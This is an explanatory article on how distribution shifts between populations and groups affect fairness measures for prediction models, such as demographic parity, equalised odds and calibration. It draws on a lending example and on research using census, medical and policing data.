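| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
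| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Is the score still calibrated? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Demographic parity still holds only under the concept drift. The lender's decisions depend on records, which don't change in that case, so it approves the same share of group B as before. Equalised odds still holds only under the label shift, which doesn't change the records of would-be repayers or of would-be defaulters. Calibration still holds only under the covariate shift. Predictive parity fails in all three cases, by between 0.11 and 0.14.

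In the concept drift column, 92 per cent of good borrowers in group B get a loan, compared with 84 per cent in group A. This measure is misleading on its own, because the lender has not approved anyone it would have refused before. Fewer people with low records would now repay, so fewer of the people the lender refuses count as good borrowers.

### Gaps that exist only in the audit

Covariate shift can also lead an auditor to find a gap that does not exist in the deployment population. Suppose the auditor tests the model in a region where group A's records are 40 per cent low, 20 per cent middle and 40 per cent high, and group B's are 50, 40 and 10. The auditor finds that the lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. The lender then uses the model in a second region, where both groups have the 40, 20, 40 mix, so there is no gap on any measure.

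The lender could do harm by acting on such an audit. To equalise selection rates in the first region, it might approve a random one in five of group B's low-record applicants, raising that group's rate from 0.50 to 0.60. In the second region, where the groups' rates had been equal, the same policy would approve group B at a rate of 0.68 and group A at 0.60, a gap of 0.08.

### What covariate shift leaves intact

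Covariate shift does not change how often the model is right about people with a given input. The lender is wrong about 20 per cent of low-record applicants, because it refuses them and 20 per cent would have repaid. It is wrong about half of middle-record applicants and 20 per cent of high-record ones. These error rates are the same in both groups and both populations. Group B's overall error rate still rises from 0.26 to 0.32, because a larger share of its applicants now have middle records and are the hardest to predict. If an auditor publishes error rates for each kind of record in each group, those rates will still be correct after a covariate shift, and anyone who knows the new mix of records can use them to calculate the new overall rates.

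A score that equals the true probability q(x, a) stays calibrated when the mix of inputs changes, because everyone with score r still has true probability r.

However, a score can be calibrated without equalling the true probability, and covariate shift can then make it miscalibrated. Suppose the lender buys a cheaper credit report that says only whether a record is low. Applicants with low records get a score of 0.20 and everyone else gets 0.70, the share of people with middle or high records who repaid in the evaluation population. The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups in that population. When group B's records change, people in group B with a score of 0.70 repay only 56 per cent of the time, while those in group A still repay 70 per cent of the time. This is the effect Tasche described. It occurs because the score merges middle and high records, and their proportions in group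 B have changed.

Group B's positive predictive value is also 0.56, because the lender approves exactly the people who score 0.70. An approval is itself a coarse score that groups together everyone above the threshold, so predictive parity can fail under covariate shift even when the lender's detailed score remains calibrated in both groups.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that, under covariate shift, the share of positive labels at each score stays the same if and only if the average true probability among the inputs with that score does not change. This is a much weaker requirement than an unchanged input distribution. In the paper's example, the inputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 in one population and on 0.5 in the other, but the score and the true probability both depend only on the distance from 0. Inputs of 1 and −1 have the same score and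 the same true probability, so it makes no difference which is more common. Calibration can stay the same and still be poor, as it does here, where a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5 in both populations. For the lender, the cheap score would stay calibrated as long as the ratio of middle to high records stayed at one to two.

In practice the average often changes. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, generated two sets of points with different distributions but the same rule for the probability of a positive label. They trained a small neural network on a sample from the first set and adjusted its scores until it was calibrated there. Among points with scores from 0.7 to 0.8, between 70 and 80 per cent were positive in the first set, but nearly all were positive in the second. The adjustment could even make the network's calibration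 on the second set worse. They note that a network that had learned the true probability would have been calibrated on both sets.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can also change with the inputs even if each score still corresponds to the same true probability, because it averages the difference between score and outcome over the people in the test. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) tests it on an overconfident model whose score is exactly right at x = 0 but is 0.99 at x = 1, where the true probability is 0.73. The expected calibration error varies clearly as the inputs move along this range. If an auditor compares this error between two groups, the result therefore also depends on where each group's inputs lie.

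One remedy is to use a multicalibrated score, which is calibrated within each group and also within a large collection of overlapping subgroups, such as young applicants with high debts. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), such a score stays calibrated under covariate shift if functions in the collection can closely approximate the importance weights. In the lending example, a score that is calibrated separately among middle records and among high records cannot assign 0.70 to both. The guarantee depends on the collection including the right subgroups before the shift.

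### Conditions under which parity measures cannot change

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, set out conditions that guarantee that a measure stays the same in a new population, and Schrouff and colleagues use most of them to diagnose failures in medicine. Each condition concerns only the inputs that the model uses:

- The error rate at each input stays the same if the probability of the label given the input does.
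- The demographic parity gap stays the same if each group has the same distribution of inputs in both populations.
- The equalised odds gap stays the same if, within each group, the people with the positive label have the same distribution of inputs in both populations, and so do the people with the negative label.
- The equal opportunity gap stays the same if this holds for the people with the positive label.

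The condition on errors is the covariate shift assumption itself. A covariate shift that changes the mix of inputs within a group breaks the condition for demographic parity by definition. It also breaks the condition for equalised odds, unless the inputs determine the label. To see why, suppose that within a group the odds of Y = 1 at every input and the ratio P(x|Y = 1) / P(x|Y = 0) both stay the same. Then, by the odds formula given earlier, the group's overall odds also stay the same, and so does its mix of inputs. The conditions can therefore all hold together only under demographic shift, when the groups change in size and nothing changes within them.

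These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the lender's table shows that a fairness measure can stay the same by accident when its condition fails. Only the condition for demographic parity can be checked without labels from the deployment population, because it involves only inputs and groups.

Since the conditions apply to the inputs the model uses, a developer may be able to satisfy them by leaving an input out. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu from a person's exposure to the virus, age group and temperature. Clinics differ in the ages of their patients and in how they take temperatures, since some rely on patients' own reports. If the model ignores temperature, its accuracy is stable across clinics. In a simulation, though, the model without temperature had larger gaps in equalised odds than the model that used it, until the researchers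 also trained it to keep those gaps small. Stability only means that the gap will be the same in a new population as in the old one.

This approach does not work if the inputs that shift are direct causes of the outcome, which is the classic case of covariate shift. Singh and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts a number Y from an input X and the group. In the evaluation population, X is 1 higher on average in group 1 than in group 0. A model that predicts X minus 1 for group 1 and X for group 0 gives both groups the same average prediction. In deployment, the average of X in group 1 rises by a further γ, and the gap in average predictions becomes γ. The evaluation data contain no information about γ, so they cannot be used to bound the gap. Singh and colleagues describe the change as measurement error in one group's input, but in their equations Y depends on the altered input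 through the same formula as before, so P(Y|X, A) is fixed and the example is a covariate shift.

### When base rates change within groups

Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalised odds carries over exactly under label shift within groups. The decision depends only on the inputs and the group, so if would-be repayers in a group have the same mix of records as before, the same share of them get a loan, and likewise for would-be defaulters. Chen and colleagues had noted in 2022 that label shift does not affect equalised odds.

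Demographic parity generally does not carry over. With true and false positive rates fixed, Asiaee and Aryan write the selection rate as a straight line in the base rate p:

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

The slope of the selection rate against the base rate is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the lender it is 0.84 − 0.36 = 0.48, so a fall of 0.12 in group B's base rate lowers its selection rate by 0.058, from 0.60 to 0.54. A better model has a steeper slope, so its selection rates change more when base rates change. A useless model, which approves good and bad borrowers equally often, has a slope of zero, so it keeps demographic parity when base rates change.

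The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, but along a curve. Written in odds, Chouldechova's identity becomes:

odds that an approved person repays = odds that anyone in the group repays × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

For group B after the label shift, this is 0.38/0.62 × 0.84/0.36 = 1.43, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 0.59.

Asiaee and Aryan checked the formulas on artificial data. As the shift grew, the equalised odds gap stayed near 0.03, while the demographic parity gap rose from about zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled a standard census income dataset. An unadjusted model's demographic parity gap was 0.15 when the two groups' base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.22 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. Because the resampling deliberately kept P(X|Y, A) fixed, these experiments confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about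 how often real changes take this form.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* points out that developers often create such a shift themselves by adding or removing positive cases to balance a training or evaluation set. The paper extends the result to a model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which the model converts each input before predicting. A representation that has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label will still do so after the groups' base rates change, but one that has the same distribution in both groups overall may not. A developer who removes all trace of the group from a representation in the evaluation data may therefore find traces of the group in the deployment data.

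Medical testing shows why equalised odds may not carry over from one population to another. Doctors call a test's true positive rate its sensitivity, and one minus its false positive rate its specificity. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) note in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test's predictive value is well known to depend on how common the disease is, but people often overlook that sensitivity and specificity vary too. Many diseases are matters of degree. Diabetes, for example, is defined by a fasting glucose level above a threshold, and a noisy test is most likely to misclassify people close to that threshold. In a population with less diabetes, a larger share of the people who have it are likely to be borderline cases, so the test misses a larger share of them.

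Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this and found that sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 per cent as diabetes became more or less common. Sensitivity also depended on how true glucose levels were distributed. When 20 per cent of people had diabetes, it was 85 per cent if the levels followed a single bell curve and 98 per cent if sick and healthy people formed two separate clusters. In these simulations, the pattern of errors at each true glucose level is fixed. In terms of the reading that a doctor sees, the shift is neither label shift, because the distribution of readings among people with diabetes changes, nor covariate shift, because the chance of diabetes at a given reading changes.

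The effect also appears in real tests, though less consistently. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found a statistically significant link between how common a disease is and a test's sensitivity or specificity. They also give a hypothetical example of a family doctor who tests patients with symptoms of a bacterial infection, 10 per cent of whom are infected. A study comparing hospital patients who have the infection with orthopaedic patients who do not finds that the test has 97 per cent sensitivity and specificity, which implies that 78 per cent of the doctor's positive results are correct. A study in the general population finds 72 per cent sensitivity and 92 per cent specificity, which implies that 50 per cent are correct.

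A test that satisfies equalised odds will still do so if a disease becomes more common in one group but the mix of mild and severe cases stays the same. If most of the new cases are mild, the test will probably miss a larger share of them, and true positive rates that were equal across groups can become unequal.

### Shifts that cancel

A fairness gap is a difference between two groups, so changes in both can cancel. If group A's records had worsened in the same way as group B's, both groups would now have a selection rate of 0.50, a true positive rate of 0.74, a false positive rate of 0.35 and a positive predictive value of 0.56. All four rates would have changed, but the gaps would still be zero because people with the same record are equally likely to repay in either group. Otherwise, the same change in records could affect the groups' error rates differently.

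Shifts in two groups can cancel out on one fairness measure but not on others. Suppose group A's mix becomes 50 per cent low, 10 per cent middle and 40 per cent high, while group B's becomes 50, 40 and 10. The lender now approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But 74 per cent of group A's approved borrowers repay, compared with 56 per cent of group B's, and the false positive rate is 0.25 for group A and 0.35 for group B.

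Asiaee and Aryan give the exact condition under which demographic parity still holds after label shift within groups, assuming the model does better than chance in both groups. The change in a group's base rate, multiplied by that group's slope, must be the same for both groups. If the slopes are 0.48 and 0.24, the base rate of the group with the smaller slope must change by twice as much, in the same direction. Asiaee and Aryan also say it is enough for both base rates to change in the same proportion, but by their formula this works only if the groups have the same false positive rate. Predictive parity has a similar condition, which follows from Chouldechova's identity. If it held before the shift, it still holds when the overall odds of a positive label are multiplied by the same factor in both groups.

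There is no general reason to expect real changes to satisfy such conditions exactly, but partial cancellation is plausible because a recession or an epidemic usually pushes every group in the same direction. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they compared a worst-case limit on the demographic parity gap, which did not account for direction, with a simulated population whose base rates changed over time. The limit was close to the true change in the gap when the groups' selection rates moved apart, but too pessimistic when they moved in the same direction.

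## Can error rates differ between groups when the same inputs mean the same thing for everyone?

They can, and they usually do. In the lender's second set of applicants, a given record implied the same chance of repaying in both groups, but good borrowers in group B were less likely to get a loan than those in group A. This gap would have appeared in the first audit, even if the lender had not moved, if each group had had these records there.

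Researchers call this covariate shift too, with the groups taking the place of the two populations:

P(X|A = 0) ≠ P(X|A = 1), while P(Y|X, A) = P(Y|X)

The groups have different mixes of inputs, but once the lender knows an applicant's input, the applicant's group adds no information about the label. This condition is stricter than covariate shift between populations as Rezaei and colleagues define it, because their definition allows applicants with the same record to repay at different rates depending on their group.

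### One threshold, two sets of error rates

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply in one region. Group A has its old mix of records, and group B has its worse mix. The lender's score is the best possible predictor and is calibrated in both groups, but the true positive rate is 0.84 in group A and 0.74 in group B. No rule based on records alone can tell which low-record applicants would repay and which would default.

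*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* proves that error rates normally differ between groups when a decision-maker applies the best threshold to everyone's true risk and that risk varies continuously from person to person. For almost every set of group risk distributions, this rule violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. "Almost every" means, roughly, that exceptions are as rare as drawing one exact number from a continuous range. Even if the rates happened to be equal, a tiny change in one group's distribution would make them differ.

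The paper's example is diabetes screening in the United States. About 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans in a national health survey have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent, they screen 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79 and 67 per cent. Doctors could screen 75 per cent of each group by using a threshold of 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would be tested unnecessarily.

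Error rates can differ widely between groups even when a score is calibrated for both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. At a threshold of 0.50, the positive predictive values are similar, at 73 and 69 per cent, but the false positive rates are 27 and 9 per cent. The rule also misses 28 per cent of positive cases in the first group and 53 per cent in the second.

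### Inframarginality

Economists encountered this problem before computer scientists did, when they tested human decisions for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed between groups. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, lenders may be accepting only exceptionally good minority applicants. The success rate of a decision is its positive predictive value, so the outcome test is a test of predictive parity.

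*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example of how the outcome test can fail. White drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Police officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent. They find contraband in 75 per cent of their searches of white drivers and 50 per cent of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against black drivers, although the officers use the same threshold for everyone.

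Discrimination in this sense concerns the margin, the level of risk at which a decision changes. A success rate or an error rate averages over everyone on one side of the margin, including people far from it, so it depends on both the decision rule and the distribution of risk. The problem is therefore called "inframarginality."

Inframarginality can also hide discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues studied 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They built a statistical model in which officers search a driver when the chance of finding contraband passes some threshold, and they used search and success rates across departments to infer the thresholds and the risk distributions together:

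| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Inferred search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test indicates discrimination against black, Hispanic and Asian drivers, while the inferred thresholds indicate it against black and Hispanic drivers but not clearly against Asian ones. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 against 13 per cent), so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The inferred thresholds suggest the opposite, at 6 per cent for black drivers and 9 per cent for white ones. Simoiu and colleagues think black drivers in Raleigh may have been more likely to carry contraband in plain view, which would raise the success rate even with a lower threshold.

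These thresholds are estimates from a model. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) point out that the data alone do not determine the thresholds, which depend partly on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), inframarginality has prompted several attempts to make outcome tests more statistically sound.

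### How groups can differ

Covariate shift is only one way groups can differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues use causal graphs to work out which fairness criteria the best possible predictor meets in each case. A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group.

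Each graph links the group A, the inputs X and the label Y. In one set, the inputs cause the label, and in the other the label causes the inputs. Pfohl and colleagues do not treat group membership as a direct cause of anything. They assume instead that some unobserved factor affects the inputs or the label and is distributed differently in the two groups. This gives four simple cases:

- Under covariate shift, the inputs cause the label and the groups differ in their inputs, but the chance of the label at each input is the same.
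- Under outcome shift, the inputs cause the label and have the same distribution in both groups, but the chance of the label at a given input differs.
- Under label shift, the label causes the inputs and the groups have different base rates, but people with the same label have the same distribution of inputs.
- Under presentation shift, the label causes the inputs and the base rates are equal, but people with the same label have different inputs in each group, as when a disease shows itself differently in men and women.

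In either set, the two simple differences can also occur together, which Pfohl and colleagues call a complex shift.

They ask whether the best predictor is guaranteed to meet two criteria. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score be equally likely to have the positive label in every group. Calibration within groups implies it, but a score can also satisfy it by being wrong to the same extent in every group. Separation requires that people with the same label have the same distribution of scores in every group, which gives equalised odds at any threshold. The answers depend on whether the predictor receives the group as an input:

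| Difference between groups | Sufficiency, group not an input | Sufficiency, group an input | Separation, group not an input | Separation, group an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complex shift | No | Yes | No | No |

A "no" means that the best predictor may fail the criterion, though it could meet it by coincidence. If the best predictor uses group membership, it always satisfies sufficiency, because its score is the true chance of the label for that person, but it is never guaranteed to satisfy separation.

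The label shift row shows how better prediction can create an error-rate gap. In the lending example, group B's base rate fell through label shift, but the lender still scored middle-record applicants at 0.50 in both groups, and equalised odds held. Middle-record applicants in group B actually had a 0.38 chance of repaying. If the lender used group membership in its score and kept its threshold of 0.5, it would refuse them, and group B's true positive rate would fall from 0.84 to 0.64.

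Leaving group membership out of a model also causes problems, unless the groups differ only by covariate shift. In the diabetes data, Asian patients have higher rates of diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a model that uses only age and body mass index therefore underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. A threshold of 1.5 per cent on its scores corresponds to an actual risk of about 3 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for white patients.

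### Controlled evaluation

If only the inputs differ between groups, an auditor should be able to make the performance gap disappear by comparing people with the same mix of inputs. Pfohl and colleagues propose to do this by reweighting the whole population until its inputs match those of one group. For group a, each person with input x gets a weight proportional to P(A = a|x), the share of people with that input who belong to the group. The auditor then calculates

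T = performance in group a − weighted performance in the whole population

By Bayes' rule, P(x) × P(a|x) equals P(x|a) × P(a), so multiplying by the weights turns the population's mix of inputs into the group's. T is zero if the label and the score depend on the group only through the inputs.

For group B in the lending example, the calculation is:

| Record | Group A | Group B | Both groups | Weight (share in group B) | Weighted number |
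|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 500 | 900 | 0.56 | 500 |
| Middle | 200 | 400 | 600 | 0.67 | 400 |
| High | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.20 | 100 |

Before weighting, the lender approves 55 per cent of all 2,000 applicants and 80 per cent of the good borrowers. After weighting, it approves 50 per cent of applicants and 74 per cent of good borrowers, the same as for group B. T is zero on every measure, so the difference in records accounts for the whole gap.

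Suppose that middle-record applicants in group B repay with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. Group B's positive predictive value is then 0.48, while the weighted population's is 0.51, so T is −0.03. The auditor learns that the groups differ in something besides their records. But T understates the difference, because two thirds of the middle-record applicants in the weighted population belong to group B. If the auditor reweighted only group A to match group B's records, group A's positive predictive value would be 0.56. The total gap between the groups is 0.22, of which 0.14 comes from the mix of records and 0.08 from the lower repayment rate.

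Pfohl and colleagues prefer to weight the whole population because comparing groups directly can be unreliable. If very few members of group A had a middle record, each would need a very large weight to represent group B's members with such records, and the result would depend on a handful of people. Weighting the whole population instead uses shares such as P(A = a|x), which are never more than 1.

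The auditor can also control for the label or the score. If the model does not use the group, controlling for inputs explains any gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the label explains any gap under label shift. Both results hold even if the model is inaccurate. If the model is the best predictor that uses the group, controlling for its score explains the gap in every case, because people with the same score have the same chance of the label, whatever their group. For other models, none of these controls is guaranteed to work in every case.

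### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial data. For each kind of difference between groups, they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. In the covariate shift setting, the single input followed a bell curve centred on −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and the chance of a positive label rose with the input in the same way in both groups.

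The results generally matched the theory. For models without access to the group, controlling for the input removed the performance differences only under covariate shift or when the groups' inputs hardly overlapped. Controlling for the label removed them only under label shift. Giving a model access to the group improved its predictions in every setting except the two where controlling for the input removed the differences. Because the researchers chose how the data were generated, the simulations confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about which differences are common in practice.

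For real data they used two prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, with records from California for 2013 to 2018. One task is to predict which working adults earn more than $50,000 a year, from inputs such as education, occupation and hours worked. The other is to predict which people aged 65 or younger with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. The share with the positive label varies widely:

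| Group | Earn over $50,000 | Have public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 30% |
| Asian | 45% | 29% |
| Multiracial | 37% | 32% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| Other | 30% | 40% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 39% |

The inputs explained more of the performance differences between groups for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved income predictions only slightly, but it improved insurance predictions for nearly every group. This suggests the income task is closer to covariate shift between groups. For insurance, people with the same recorded inputs have different chances of being covered depending on their group, perhaps because the survey inputs leave out a relevant factor. Pfohl and colleagues do not know the true causal structure of either task. They also did not apply the survey's person weights, so the figures may not represent California's population.

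Another problem in the income task was that the model without access to group membership failed sufficiency for the smallest group, "Other", which had 8,910 of the roughly 950,000 people. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group contributed so little data.

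### What controlled evaluation can miss

Pfohl and colleagues warn that the test can miss poor fit. Under covariate shift, a very bad model that ignores the group passes just as the best one does, because it makes the same mistakes about everyone with the same input. For example, a lender might train its model on few applicants with middle records, wrongly score them at 0.3 and refuse them all. The true positive rate falls to 0.64 in group A and 0.21 in group B, a gap of 0.43, compared with 0.10 for the best model. T, controlled for records, is zero for both models, so an auditor who looked only at T could mistake the extra 0.33 for an unavoidable result of group B's records.

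Controlling for the score does not reveal the error in this case either, because people who score 0.3 repay half the time in both groups. The auditor would have to compare scores with actual repayment rates to notice it, and some bad scores pass that check too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If the groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated for both, but the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

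The test can also succeed for the wrong reason when inputs nearly reveal the group. The weights are then close to 1 for group B and close to 0 for everyone else, so the weighted "whole population" is mostly group B itself, and T is near zero whatever the model does. This could easily happen with hundreds of detailed inputs.

A biased sample can also hide errors in the scores. Suppose the lender's files are missing half of the people who defaulted, in both groups. The odds of repaying at each record then appear twice as high as they are, and low-record applicants seem to repay a third of the time instead of a fifth. The scores are too high by the same amount in both groups, so comparing the groups' calibration does not reveal the error. If only group B's defaulters are missing, the error differs between the groups, but it cannot be detected from the files alone. Pfohl and colleagues conclude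 that neither ordinary nor controlled evaluation is reliable on a biased sample without explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

### The case for equal error rates

The lender refuses loans to 100 of group B's 380 good borrowers because it cannot tell them apart from people who would default. Hardt and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should bear the burden of this uncertainty, even if the gap between groups A and B comes entirely from their records. A lender can buy better data or build a better model, but a rejected applicant cannot. Under a profit-maximising rule, the lender may not find it worthwhile to classify a small group well. Equal opportunity requires it to lend more freely to a group it predicts badly, so it gains from predicting better.

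Raising group B's true positive rate to 0.84 would be expensive for the lender in the example. It would have to approve about 39 per cent of the group's low-record applicants at random, and about 157 of these 196 additional loans would default. The false positive rate in group B would rise from 0.35 to 0.61, compared with 0.36 in group A. The lender could avoid most of those losses if it found an input that separated good low-record borrowers from bad ones, and Hardt and colleagues want to give lenders this incentive to look for one.

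"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated how much profit lenders would lose by meeting different fairness criteria, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and counting someone as in default after a debt went unpaid for at least 90 days. With a single threshold for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for loans than white or Asian people who would not. That threshold earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8 per cent for thresholds that met equal opportunity, 80.2 per cent for equalised odds and 69.8 per cent for demographic parity. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups than for white people, so better prediction might close part of the gap.

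Equal error rates also limit what else a decision rule can achieve. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that if a rule has equal error rates in two groups with different base rates, then

overall error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − gap in selection rates / gap in base rates)

where p is the base rate of both groups together. In the lending example p is 0.44 and the base rates differ by 0.12. If the lender also wanted equal selection rates, the right-hand side would be 0.44, and it would do no better than by refusing everyone. To be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time with equal error rates, it would have to approve the two groups at rates more than 0.09 apart.

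A 2019 bill in Idaho would have required tools that assess defendants' risk before trial to have equal error rates, but it did not pass. Hardt and colleagues make a more modest claim for their criterion, presenting it as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", and say that a violation calls for further investigation.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that error rates alone cannot settle such an investigation. In one of their scenarios, repayment depends only on wealth, and wealth differs between racial groups. This is covariate shift between groups, and a score based on wealth fails equalised odds. In another, the best score combines a person's financial activity with a feature that merely reveals race, such as the language spoken at home. Most people would object more to the second score than to the first. But the numbers were chosen to make the joint distribution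 of label, race and score identical in both scenarios, so any test that uses only these three must give the same result for both.

### Should an audit adjust for the inputs?

Controlled evaluation also uses the inputs, but it would not distinguish the two scenarios on its own. If the auditor controls for every input, T is zero in both. In the second scenario, it is zero because language reveals race completely. To tell the scenarios apart, the auditor has to decide that language is not a legitimate reason for a lower score and leave it out of the controls.

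Jung and colleagues call this "included-variable bias", a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and was illegal. A statistician who compared only black and white employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, or none, because the policy excluded people through the diploma requirement. Redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, would likewise not show up in an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood.

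An auditor who adjusts for too few factors can mistake other differences between groups for discrimination. This can happen when lenders consider payment history, the groups' payment histories differ, and the auditor has no data on them.

Audits that hold the inputs fixed have a related limit. In one experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in the race suggested by the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, note that such a study captures a single moment in a longer process and so underestimates discrimination. It would not count, for instance, any earlier unfairness that made real applicants' résumés differ.

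Jung and colleagues propose a compromise. They use all the available inputs to estimate each person's risk, then compare how the groups are treated at the same level of risk. An input can then justify a difference in treatment only as far as it predicts the outcome, so a diploma that had little to do with performance would justify very little. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, police searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people. The disparity was substantially larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for every input.

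The compromise relies on accurate outcome data. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that US police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model trained on arrests can overstate black defendants' risk. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that a lender that underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group, which strengthens the case for parity criteria that raise the group's selection rate.

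Even if the data are correct, one can still object that the inputs record past injustice. Suppose group B has worse records because earlier lenders refused its members loans that could have helped them build better ones. People with poor records may now really be less likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Controlling for records or for risk then leaves no gap in error rates, even though lenders continue to refuse loans to members of group B. Pfohl and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where predicting the outcome accurately for each group serves the goal of fairness, and they do not settle when it does.

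That condition is easiest to meet in medicine, where an accurate prediction mostly benefits the patient. If poor living conditions have caused more diabetes in one group, screening more of its members is a sensible response, even though it raises their false positive rate. A false positive does far more harm when a court uses the prediction to detain someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore argues for equal false positive rates in detention decisions, equal false negative rates in screening tests that lead only to a second look, and calibration in scores that a physician compares with a single threshold.

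## What happened to measured fairness when models were moved to new populations?

When researchers have tested one model in several places, its fairness gaps have usually differed, and sometimes the group it treated worse has differed too. Overall accuracy has predicted these differences poorly. The evidence comes mainly from US census data and hospitals, which provide the same kinds of records for people in different places.

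### Income models in other US states

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a set of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, including the two that Pfohl and colleagues later studied. They trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a standard method for data in tables, on data from one state to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people from that state and from each of the other 49. They measured its accuracy and its demographic parity gap, which is the share of white people it predicted to be high earners minus the same share for black people.

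Both figures varied substantially between states, and either could rise or fall. Ding and colleagues also adjusted the model's thresholds for each group until demographic parity held in the training state, but the adjusted model could still violate parity in other states.

A model trained on the whole country had a gap of 17.7 percentage points, and adjusting its thresholds nationally cut the gap to 0.3. But a national figure is an average over the states, so a model can meet parity nationally while favouring white people in some states and black people in others. When Ding and colleagues trained and adjusted a separate model in each state, the national gap was about as small, at −0.6 points, and accuracy was one point higher.

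A fixed model's demographic parity gap depends only on the inputs in each group, so, apart from sampling error, the gap changed between states because the groups' ages, jobs, education and other inputs differed. The experiment does not show whether people with the same inputs are equally likely to earn $50,000 in every state. They probably are not, since pay for the same job varies across the country, so the shift was probably compound.

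The gap was much steadier over time. Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but its demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, as did the gaps of models they had adjusted for fairness. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that the population's mix of ages and jobs changes little in four years, while wages rise and the cut-off stays at $50,000. This change in wages is concept drift, which did not change the selection rate in the lender's example. The test was also fairly gentle, because there was no recession in those four years.

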